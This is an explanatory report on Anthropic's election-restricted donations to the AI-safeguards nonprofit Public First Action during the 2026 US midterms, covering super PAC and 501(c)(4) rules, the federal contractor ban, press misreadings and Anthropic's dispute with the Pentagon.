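# Anthropic's restricted donations to Public First Action and the 2026 US midterms

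## The donation, the group that received it and the April 2026 report

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. The midterm elections for the House and about a third of the Senate were less than nine months away, and much of the press assumed the money was meant for them. In mid-April Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that the gift was made on the condition that Public First Action not use it to influence federal elections.

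The donation was easy to misread. Bloomberg Government did so in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Reuters reported that the company would spend the sum to back candidates, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) said the money went to a super PAC, a kind of committee that exists to spend on elections. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* came closer, describing the recipient as an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs. Anthropic's announcement (2026) neither promised election spending nor ruled it out.

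### The two networks

Public First Action was created in response to Leading the Future, a political network that a group of technology investors and executives launched in August 2025, with $100 million behind it, to fight what they regarded as unnecessary regulation of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) listed the early backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The network's leaders were Zac Moffatt, who had been a digital director for Republican Mitt Romney's campaign, and Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as Fortune (2025) noted, and Leading the Future followed Fairshake's model.

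The network's central super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects large donations and passes part of the money to affiliates. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $5 million each to Think Big PAC and American Mission PAC and $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Each of the two PACs received another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, according to Wikiwand's *Leading the Future*.

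Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, announced an organisation called Public First and two super PACs in late 2025. According to a news item on the Institute for Family Studies site, the groups aimed to promote AI safeguards and counter the technology industry's $100 million. The network now has four parts, including its parent, Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's gift. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans.

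The remaining part is a super PAC confusingly called Public First. It is bipartisan and buys no election advertising of its own. Transformer's *Public First*, a page in the publication's tracker of AI campaign money, puts the group's independent expenditures at zero. The group collects money and passes it to the other two super PACs. Axios found that it sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values in the first quarter of 2026.

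Anthropic's announcement listed four policy aims that it shared with Public First Action:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the leading AI companies manage risk;
- a strong federal framework for AI, and no federal override of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards itself;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at the gravest near-term dangers, which Anthropic named as biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes possible.

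Public First Action and Leading the Future disagree mostly about federal law overriding state laws. Both networks say they want national rules, but Leading the Future wants them to replace a patchwork of state laws, while Public First Action wants the state laws to stand until Congress passes something stricter.

### How a dollar gets from a donor to an advertisement

Anthropic's condition only makes sense against the rules for two kinds of organisation, and the difference between them runs through everything that follows.

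Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a "social welfare" group exempt from income tax under that section of the US tax code. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules allow such a group to work for or against candidates, but not as its primary activity. According to Transformer, this is usually read to mean that election work must stay below half of the group's spending, so a group that spends $50 million could put a little under $25 million into elections. Lobbying has no such limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). The group does not have to disclose its donors to the public, and according to Ballotpedia, it no longer has to name them on its tax documents either.

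A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not contribute to candidates or parties. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* and a related case, *SpeechNow*, made them possible. They must name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June, lists the name, address, employer and job of each large donor, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million.

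Super PACs mainly buy independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines these as spending on communications that expressly call for the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with the candidate, the candidate's committee, a party or their agents. Defending Our Values PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a one-page form from May 2026, records a typical example. The PAC spent $20,080.21 on mailers about Alexandra Mealer, a candidate it supported in a Texas runoff, and its treasurer certified under penalty of perjury that nobody had coordinated them with a campaign.

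Reports like the Texas one are due within a day or two of the spending, but in an election year a committee like the Public First super PAC names its donors once a quarter. The public can therefore know about a super PAC's spending for weeks without knowing where the money came from.

A 501(c)(4) organisation such as Public First Action, Inc. may give money to a super PAC because it is a corporation, and super PACs may accept unlimited contributions from corporations, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor but does not have to report who gave to the nonprofit. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money is not necessarily disclosed.

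No public record has to name a person who gave money to Public First Action in the autumn of 2025. On 24 December 2025, by Citation Needed's dating, Public First Action gave $50,000 to Defending Our Values, which reported Public First Action as the donor. By mid-February Defending Our Values was running advertisements in Nebraska for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who wants to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). It eventually spent $262,625 in support of Ricketts, as Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows, and reported that too. The public can therefore trace the money back to Public First Action, but no further. Campaign finance lawyers call this dark money, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes as election spending by groups that do not disclose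 where their money comes from.

A super PAC pools its receipts, so outsiders can't prove that the $50,000 went to Nebraska rather than to a Texas primary, and the sum is less than a fifth of what the PAC spent on Ricketts. The money also very probably didn't come from Anthropic, since it moved seven weeks before the company announced its gift.

Public First Action also buys advertisements in its own name. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, it launched one in Tennessee about Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who was then running for governor. Axios described the advertisement as support for two of Blackburn's bills, one on children's online safety and the other on a national AI framework. McNamee, in *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*, described the same campaign as support for her run for governor. If Axios was right, this was an issue advertisement,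 which may name a politician and praise a policy but does not tell viewers how to vote. A 501(c)(4) organisation can run issue advertisements without using up its allowance for election work. The differing press descriptions suggest that these can be hard to distinguish from election advertisements.

### What Transformer reported in April

Transformer's report made three claims.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the restriction on using the donation for elections after Transformer asked whether it complied with the contractor ban, the federal law that forbids companies with government contracts to make political contributions. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction, and Transformer said that earlier articles, including its own, had assumed there was none.

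Nobody outside the network therefore knew who was paying for its election work. By then, the three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million, but the FEC's records showed only one contribution from Public First Action, the $50,000 it gave the previous December. Carson had told the *New York Times* two months earlier that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked whether that figure referred to the nonprofit or to the super PACs, a spokesperson for the group did not answer, and did not say how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections.

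Candidates who favour safeguards might also be outspent even more heavily than people had expected. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million. Carson had always conceded that his side had far less money, but argued that it needed less because the public agreed with it. Anthropic's backing, and the prospect of many more millions from a fast-growing company, had made Public First Action look like a credible counterweight. Transformer thought this impression had probably been useful in itself, because it could attract other donors and reassure politicians that they could support regulation without losing their seats. It concluded that the group looked more like "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's money in the races.

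These claims are not equally well supported. Transformer's source for the restriction was Anthropic's spokesperson, whose word is good evidence that Anthropic set the condition but weaker evidence of how Public First Action applied it. The super PACs' funding was unclear partly because the first-quarter donor reports were due that week. The warning about spending was a forecast made more than six months before the vote, and it assumed that no other donor would fill the gap. There was already some reason to doubt that assumption, because Carson told Axios the same week that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand. If so, at least $30 million of it had come from sources other than Anthropic, and Anthropic's condition did not apply to that money. The sections below cover later evidence on all three claims.

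### Timeline

- **25 August 2025.** Leading the Future launches with $100 million in backing.
- **25 November 2025.** Defending Our Values dates its registration with the FEC to this day. An amended version, Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), names Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First as its affiliates.
- **24 December 2025.** Public First Action gives $50,000 to Defending Our Values.
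- **12 February 2026.** Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action.
- **Mid-April 2026.** Transformer reports the election-use restriction, in the week when the super PACs' first-quarter filings fall due.
- **4 May 2026.** Dario Amodei makes a personal gift of $1 million to the Public First super PAC. It reached the news on 16 July, through Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.
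- **June 2026.** Both networks spend in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Fortune (2026) called it the only race so far in which the two sides had fought each other directly.
- **30 June 2026.** Public First Action says that it has raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).
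- **21 July 2026.** Anthropic (2026) announces a second $20 million for Public First Action and this time states the restriction publicly, for both gifts.
- **3 November 2026.** The midterm elections take place.

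## What Anthropic and Public First Action said about the money

Anthropic's account of its gifts changed twice between February and July 2026. In February, Anthropic mentioned no restriction. In April, it ruled out using the money for federal elections, and on 21 July, when it announced a second $20 million, it ruled out state and local elections as well.

### The February post and how the press read it

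Before Anthropic had given any money, reporters were asking whether it would pay for election work. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that senior employees were discussing ways for the company to spend money on politics. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* then reported that neither Brad Carson nor a spokesperson for his group would promise to refuse Anthropic's money, and that Anthropic did not reply when asked about a possible gift. Carson said he had been discussing with donors the need to check "the unmatched election spending of those opposed to AI safeguards".

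The February announcement had an audience that was already thinking about elections. In it, Anthropic described Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) organisation that would "support public education about AI, promote safeguards, and ensure America leads the AI race", which is how one would describe an issue group. But further down, Anthropic complained that few organised efforts existed to "help mobilize people and politicians who understand what's at stake", while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It wrote that Public First Action was working to fill that gap.

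Leading the Future was the best-known organisation on the other side. Its super PACs buy election advertising, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a group filling the gap would do the same. But "mobilizing politicians" could also just mean lobbying them.

Most reporters took Anthropic's statement to mean election spending. Courtney Rozen's Reuters story even cited the statement as the source for the claim that Anthropic would back candidates. Bloomberg Government's story was more careful than its headline. It described the money as going to a group that backed congressional candidates, which was true of the network as a whole, and presented the gift as a response to Leading the Future's plan to "stack Congress" with its allies. Axios explained the gift's importance by pointing to super PACs that were raising millions to sway voters.

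A week later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a political action committee "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for the US House. Anthropic later said its money could not pay for this kind of spending.

Public First Action had given reporters good reason to connect Anthropic's gift with the group's advertisements and candidate plans, since news of all three came in the same week. On the day of Anthropic's post, the group announced two advertising campaigns, one of its own for Senator Marsha Blackburn and one by its super PAC, Defending Our Values, for Senator Pete Ricketts. It did not say what either would cost. Axios reported the next day that the group was also sending a questionnaire on AI policy to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general.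 According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Public First Action*, the group planned to support 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races.

### Two months without a correction

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action publicly corrected these reports before Transformer asked Anthropic about the contractor ban in April. The spokesperson described the restriction and said the gift was "exclusively in support of" the group's mission to educate the public on AI policy and promote safe AI.

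News of the restriction did not spread widely at first. In the same week, Axios reviewed the network's first-quarter filings and named Anthropic as the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, but did not mention a restriction.

Public First Action said less than Anthropic did. It declined to discuss its donors when a reporter asked about them for Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to raise the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". So even after the restriction was public, the group still described its purpose in terms of the election. It could do so consistently because it had other donors whose money it could spend on elections, but the description did little to help anyone tell that money apart from Anthropic's.

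CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported on 9 July that a Public First Action spokesman had confirmed the $20 million was for educating the public on AI policy and not for political purposes. This is CNBC's paraphrase, so the words "political purposes" should not be given much weight. They would be broader than anything Anthropic itself had said and, taken literally, might rule out lobbying.

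### From "federal" to "federal, state, or local"

Anthropic announced its second gift twelve days later. It said in the first paragraph of the announcement that both gifts were for the group's "public education and policy mission" and could not be used "to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office".

The rest of the post went further on policy than the February post, in which Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency. Anthropic now wrote that transparency was not enough, because its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and other models would follow. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and, as a last resort, slow or block the release of a dangerous model. It also called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose their own measures. Anthropic was thus trying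 to influence candidates' positions while saying that its money could not help elect them.

Press coverage was much better this time. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026) called the recipient a lobbying organisation, quoted the restriction and explained what an issue advertisement was. Axios (2026) also reported the restriction. Reuters made one error, writing that the network's committees had "donated to" Ricketts and other candidates, which super PACs are not allowed to do.

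The three added words, "state, or local", matter because much of the fight over AI regulation is about state law. Governors sign or veto AI bills, and state attorneys general enforce many of the resulting laws, which is presumably why Public First Action sent its questionnaire to candidates for both offices. Leading the Future was also active in state races. Axios reported in February that it was putting $5 million behind Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. The July wording barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's money to answer that kind of spending, which a condition covering only federal elections would have allowed.

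The two February advertising campaigns show the difference. Ricketts was running for re-election to the US Senate, a federal office, while Blackburn, though a sitting senator, was running for governor, a state office. Her case also depends on the advertisement's purpose, which press descriptions left unclear.

| Possible use of Anthropic's money | Allowed under the April wording (federal elections)? | Allowed under the July wording (federal, state or local office)? |
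|---|---|---|
| Public First Action's Blackburn advertisement, if its purpose was to promote her bills | Yes | Yes |
| The same advertisement, if its purpose was to help her become governor | Probably, because governor is a state office | No |
| Defending Our Values' advertisements for Ricketts' re-election | No | No |

The "probably" is there because the spokesperson also said in April that the gift was exclusively for public education and the promotion of safe AI. Read strictly, that would rule out an advertisement meant to elect a governor, even though it had nothing to do with a federal election.

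Public First Action had enough money from other donors to pay for a campaign in Tennessee, so none of this shows that Anthropic paid for the Blackburn advertisement.

Neither version of the restriction clearly rules out campaigning for or against ballot measures, which have no candidates and which voters in many states also decide on election day. Anthropic may not have had such a use in mind.

One possible explanation for the change in wording is that the condition had always covered every office, and the spokesperson in April mentioned only the federal part because Transformer had asked about a federal law. Another is that Anthropic widened the condition between April and July, when it was arranging the second gift. The July post slightly favours the first explanation because it describes how both donations "were made", as if the terms dated from the start. But Anthropic might have written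 the same sentence if it had amended the first agreement.

### The unpublished agreement

The gift agreement would answer this, but it is unpublished, and Anthropic's statements leave out three things that matter.

Anthropic has never given a date for the restriction, and everything known about the timing comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic imposed the restriction in February, Reuters and Bloomberg were wrong from the first day, and Anthropic and Public First Action let the error stand for two months. If Anthropic added it later, perhaps after receiving the question about campaign finance law, the February stories were closer to the truth when they appeared. The spokesperson's statement that Anthropic "restricted its donation" fits the first version better, and there is no positive evidence for the second.

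The restriction's scope also depends on what "influence" means. An agreement could define it narrowly, as paying for messages that tell people how to vote, or broadly enough to cover any advertisement that praises a candidate shortly before an election. Under the narrow definition, Public First Action could use Anthropic's money for the Blackburn advertisement, whatever its purpose, as long as the advertisement did not ask anyone to vote for her. Under the broad definition, it might have to use someone else's money. Outsiders don't know which definition applies, or whether the agreement has one.

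The third gap is enforcement. Donors who restrict a gift can require the recipient to keep the money in a separate account, report on how it was spent and return anything it misuses. Anthropic has not said whether it asked for any of this. Without such terms, the restriction would depend on Public First Action's bookkeeping and good faith. Those may be enough, but nobody outside the two organisations can check.

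### Did the ambiguity help Public First Action?

Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action by attracting donors and reassuring politicians. It also argued that, by leaving the record uncorrected, Anthropic and the group kept up an appearance of electoral strength without having to spend the money.

The part about donors can be roughly tested. If the appearance of Anthropic's backing had been drawing in money, fundraising should have gone well between February and April and fallen off once the restriction became public. The public figures suggest the opposite. Carson's total was nearly $50 million in February, and in mid-April he said that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand. By then it had also passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, so it had raised somewhat more than in February, but there is no sign of a large increase. By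 30 June the total was above $80 million. Axios reported that $20 million of this had arrived in the previous ten days, and a person familiar with the matter said that none of the new money was Anthropic's.

These are rough numbers that the group supplied itself. Carson's February figure may have included the super PACs' money, and cash on hand is not the same as money raised. The June surge also has another plausible explanation. It came around the time of the New York primary that Bores lost, and the organisers attributed it to anger at the other side's spending against candidates who favoured regulation. Many donors may also never have heard of the restriction, since journalists kept calling the network "Anthropic-backed". The figures don't refute Transformer, but they show that Public First Action could raise a great deal of money after information about the restriction was publicly available.

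The misunderstanding may even have cost the group money. Someone who believed that a company of Anthropic's size was paying for the election advertisements had less reason to pay for them too. After April, people who wanted those advertisements knew the money had to come from elsewhere, and some of Anthropic's own staff gave to the super PACs in May and June. Both this explanation and the claim that the ambiguity brought donors in are speculation.

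The claim about politicians is harder to test, because legislators seldom say that a super PAC has emboldened them. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more bills and more discussion of AI legislation, but CNBC tied this to worries about powerful new models such as Mythos. If Anthropic's money was also meant to make Leading the Future hesitate, it failed in the race that mattered most, the one involving Bores. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him by 19 February, when Bloomberg was describing the committee supporting him as Anthropic's. CNBC put the eventual figure at about $8 million.

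The group's strength was at least partly real. CNBC counted $20 million in spending by Public First Action's side through the end of June, nearly six times what its super PACs had reported when Transformer called the group a paper tiger.

Neither Anthropic's July post nor the spokesman's remark to CNBC addressed Transformer's argument. In Anthropic's defence, it had written of public education from the start, had never promised to pay for campaign advertisements, and wasn't responsible for every headline. But Reuters had attributed the claim about candidates to Anthropic's own statement, and a company usually asks for a correction when a news agency gets something that important wrong. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to speak up, because the *Washington Examiner* had already asked whether a gift to the group would be a way around the contractor ban, and a published restriction would have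 been the obvious answer. Its silence is therefore odd, whether or not it helped anyone, though inattention would explain it about as well as strategy does.

### Accounts in the autumn

After the July post, any journalist could find the restriction on Anthropic's website. Several accounts from the last two months of the campaign were still unclear about it, some more seriously than others.

The plainest error was in the *New York Post*, where *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) described Public First Action as a super PAC and moved directly from Anthropic's $40 million to the money spent on Bores. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About* (Houghtaling, 2026), a *New Republic* article about a House race, had a standfirst about "Super PACs backed by AI giant Anthropic". "Backed" is defensible in a loose sense, since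 Anthropic supports the super PACs' parent, but most readers will take it to mean that Anthropic paid for the advertisements.

Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that specialises in this area of law, made a similar mistake in late September. The introduction to its study listed Anthropic among companies and individuals who had together given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". If that total includes Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth of it is money that Anthropic says cannot be used to elect anyone.

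The day before the election, the investigative outlet Bellingcat published *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online advertising campaigns. The article correctly reported that Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million and that Public First Action funded super PACs. But it stated these facts in consecutive sentences without mentioning there that Anthropic's donations were restricted, so a reader would naturally infer that Anthropic's money funded the super PACs.

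Some of the confusion comes from how people sort campaign finance data. Citation Needed's undated tracker of the network's money describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic and lists "Anthropic PBC" among the top donors to the super PACs, at $3,154,900. That total consists entirely of personal gifts from six employees, including Dario Amodei, which the tracker groups under their employer's name. Readers who see only the total may think the company itself gave to a super PAC.

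Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept article from 29 October, that Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC network, while Anthropic gave millions to the associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used on elections.

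## Why a government contractor would restrict its gift

According to The Intercept, a chief executive paid for election spending and the company paid for something else. US law makes the same distinction, barring companies with federal contracts from putting money into federal elections but allowing their employees to do so. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million and was arguing with the department over the terms of a new deployment.

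### What the contractor ban forbids

The ban is in one section of federal election law, the U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors*. It covers any person or company that contracts with the United States to supply services, goods, land or buildings, if Congress appropriated any of the money that pays for them. The FEC's regulations, in eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, add that the contract must be with the federal government itself. A company that sells to a state agency can give, even if the state pays with federal money. A company whose products reach federal agencies only through another contractor can apparently give too.

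The ban begins when negotiations open or the agency requests proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the company finishes the work or negotiations end, whichever comes later. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises contractors, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that bidders who never win a contract may fall under the ban while they negotiate. The FEC counts any modification of a contract as a contract, so a company renegotiating an old one is probably covered too.

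During that period the contractor may not make or promise a contribution, "directly or indirectly", to a party, committee or candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". The FEC's regulations also ban expenditures, so a contractor can't buy its own election advertising. The regulations exempt state and local elections. The FEC's guide *Federal government contractors* (2024) confirms that the ban covers gifts to super PACs.

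The law also bars anyone from knowingly soliciting a forbidden contribution from a contractor, which gave Public First Action its own reason to want a restriction. Anthropic's Pentagon deal was public knowledge, and Brad Carson could hardly have claimed not to know about it after a reporter had asked his group about it.

The FEC doesn't appear to read "any political purpose" literally, since a literal reading would stop a contractor from paying a nonprofit to lobby Congress. In a case against the Hamilton Company, the FEC's legal analysis began with election law's general definition of a contribution, a gift made "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office" (enclosed with the letter closing the case, Mueller, 2022). Under this definition, whether a gift counts as a contribution depends on the donor's purpose, and a gift for lobbying or public education doesn't count. But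 Hamilton had given to a super PAC, so the FEC didn't need to decide how the definition applies to a nonprofit that does some education and some election work.

### Three ways Anthropic could have given the money

If Anthropic had given its $20 million directly to the Public First super PAC, the gift would have been illegal. Money given to a super PAC is a contribution, and Anthropic was a government contractor, which meant it could not make contributions.

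The only serious counterargument is constitutional. Since *Citizens United*, ordinary corporations have been able to give super PACs unlimited amounts, on the theory that independent spending does not corrupt candidates. The oil company Marathon Petroleum argued that the same theory should protect contractors, according to Mondaq's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions*, but then settled with the FEC. Engel noted in Bloomberg Government that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on contractors' contributions in *Wagner v. FEC* in 2015, and that attempts to test the ban's limits tend to bring more risk than reward.

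If Anthropic had given the money to Public First Action with an understanding that the nonprofit would pass it to the super PACs, that would have been earmarking, which the words "directly or indirectly" cover. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner before the gift that earmarking of this kind "would still be enforceable as a violation of the law". It would be hard to prove, though, because the super PACs' filings would name only the nonprofit, and the understanding might never have been written down.

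The purpose of an unrestricted gift to Public First Action would have been hard to judge. The nonprofit could have spent the money on research or lobbying, or transferred it to a super PAC. Anthropic could have said, perhaps sincerely, that it wanted to educate the public. But Public First Action had affiliated super PACs and had announced plans to support dozens of candidates. An investigator could have argued that a donor who knew this and attached no conditions was giving at least partly to influence elections.

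The Washington Examiner warned in late 2025 that Anthropic could fund super PACs through the nonprofit, and called this a loophole. A company could get away with this, but it would not be legal, because using the nonprofit for this purpose would be making an indirect contribution. The law is unclear only when the company gives without any such plan and leaves the choice to the recipient.

A company unsure of its legal position can normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. Anthropic couldn't get one because the agency needs at least four commissioners to issue such opinions, and it had only two when Anthropic made its gifts. A restriction was an easy way to avoid the question. If the gift agreement forbids any use in federal elections, it is very hard to argue that the donor's purpose was to influence one.

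### Anthropic's contracts and the break with the Pentagon

Anthropic was a contractor in February 2026 on almost any reading of the rules. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August, gives the clearest account of its government work. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches.

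The government had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon received a special version through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those indirect sales might not have made Anthropic a contractor, but the 2025 agreements very probably did.

Companies in similar positions have tried to defend their donations. Hamilton said it wasn't a government contractor because it had only filled purchase orders and never won a contract through a formal request for proposals. The FEC found that at least one of its deals, for maintaining robots in a military drug-testing programme, was clearly a contract. Suffolk Construction, a building firm, said that federal contracts were a small fraction of its business. According to Fox News' *Federal contractor fined for illegally donating $200,000 to pro-Hillary Clinton super PAC*, the FEC replied that the firm's gift was not small. So Anthropic would probably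 have gained nothing by pointing out that most of its customers are private.

Anthropic was also negotiating with the department over military use of Claude. In the autumn of 2025 the department told the company to drop all its limits on that use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei and a senior Pentagon official emailed each other draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026. Anthropic announced the gift on 12 February, during these talks, and Amodei gave the *New York Times* an interview about the disputed issues the same day.

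The talks broke down two weeks later. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg Law's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress promised to fight the ban.

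Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different statutes. The courts have disagreed:

- **California.** Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and again, after seeing the government's internal record, on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process.
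- **Washington, D.C.** The federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges gave more weight to the military's control of its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September a panel of the court upheld the designation by two votes to one and found "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

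On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### Did Anthropic stop being a contractor?

Anthropic may still have needed to restrict its second gift, in July 2026, even if the government had dropped it as a contractor. The ban stops applying only when a contractor has finished its work and has no negotiations open, and it isn't clear that Anthropic had reached that point.

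The Defense Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Six months from Trump's order runs to late August, so Anthropic may still have been working for the government when it announced the second gift on 21 July. Judge Lin's March ruling had also blocked some of the government's measures, which makes it harder to tell what other agencies were doing then.

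The status of the negotiations is even less clear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department kept pursuing a contract immediately after the break, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing collaboration on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, but outsiders can't tell whether those discussions were contract negotiations. A cautious lawyer would still have told Anthropic to act as though the ban applied.

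The ban would no longer apply to Anthropic if it completed its last federal contract and opened no new talks. It could then lawfully give to a super PAC, even if it returned to government work a year later. But its lawsuits suggest that it wants government business, since they are meant to remove the obstacles to it. Winning them wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything.

### How the FEC has punished contractors

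Contractors have little to fear from the penalties. Jensen and Wittenwyler's *Government Contractors And Pay-To-Play Laws* described the FEC's first fine for a contractor's gift to a super PAC, imposed on Suffolk Construction. Few others followed. Roll Call's *FEC fines Florida-based company for illegal contribution* called the penalty against Ring Power, a machinery dealer, rare. Doyle's *Navy Contractor Fined in Rare Campaign Finance Enforcement Case* used the same word for the fine against Alpha Marine Services, a tugboat company. The Political Law Briefing blog described the fine against AshBritt, a disaster-response firm, as the largest yet under the ban.

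| Contractor | Gifts to super PACs | Fine | Fine as a share of the gifts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 | 17% | Jensen and Wittenwyler |
| Ring Power | $50,000 | $9,500 | 19% | Roll Call |
| Alpha Marine Services | $100,000 | $17,000 | 17% | Doyle |
| AshBritt | $525,000 | $125,000 | 24% | Political Law Briefing |
| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 | 19% | Mueller |

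At these rates, an illegal gift of $20 million would have cost Anthropic between $3.4 million and $4.8 million. The estimate is crude because the FEC has never dealt with a contractor's gift near that size. The largest penalty of any kind in the FEC's *Selected Cases in which the Civil Penalties are $50,000 or Greater* (2025), which goes back to 1980, is $3.8 million. Hamilton, Suffolk and Ring Power got their contributions back, so the fine was most of what the violation cost them.

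Many violations probably go unpunished. *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban* (Shaw 2019) identified at least seven companies with active federal contracts that had given to political committees in the 2018 election cycle alone. Even the Hamilton case, in which the company admitted the facts, nearly stalled. *MUR #7887* shows that the FEC's commissioners first split three to three, then unanimously approved a version of the legal analysis with different edits. They dismissed the complaint against the super PAC that had taken the money.

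All five fines in the table were for gifts a company made in its own name to a group that had to report them. Gifts through a nonprofit are much harder to catch. Holman told the Washington Examiner that he had filed many complaints about contractors' indirect gifts and that none had led to enforcement.

The same article cited an example from Taylor Lincoln, also of Public Citizen. By Lincoln's account, Koch Industries moved $274 million through dark money groups in the 2012 election cycle, while its subsidiary Georgia-Pacific held more than $50 million in federal contracts. Two of the groups later paid $190,000 in fines. That matches the total of the penalties the FEC lists for American Future Fund and the 60 Plus Association, which were for failing to disclose who had paid for election messages, not for violating the contractor ban. The ban might not have applied to Koch Industries, since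 its subsidiary held the contracts. Public Citizen later petitioned the FEC to extend the ban to parent companies.

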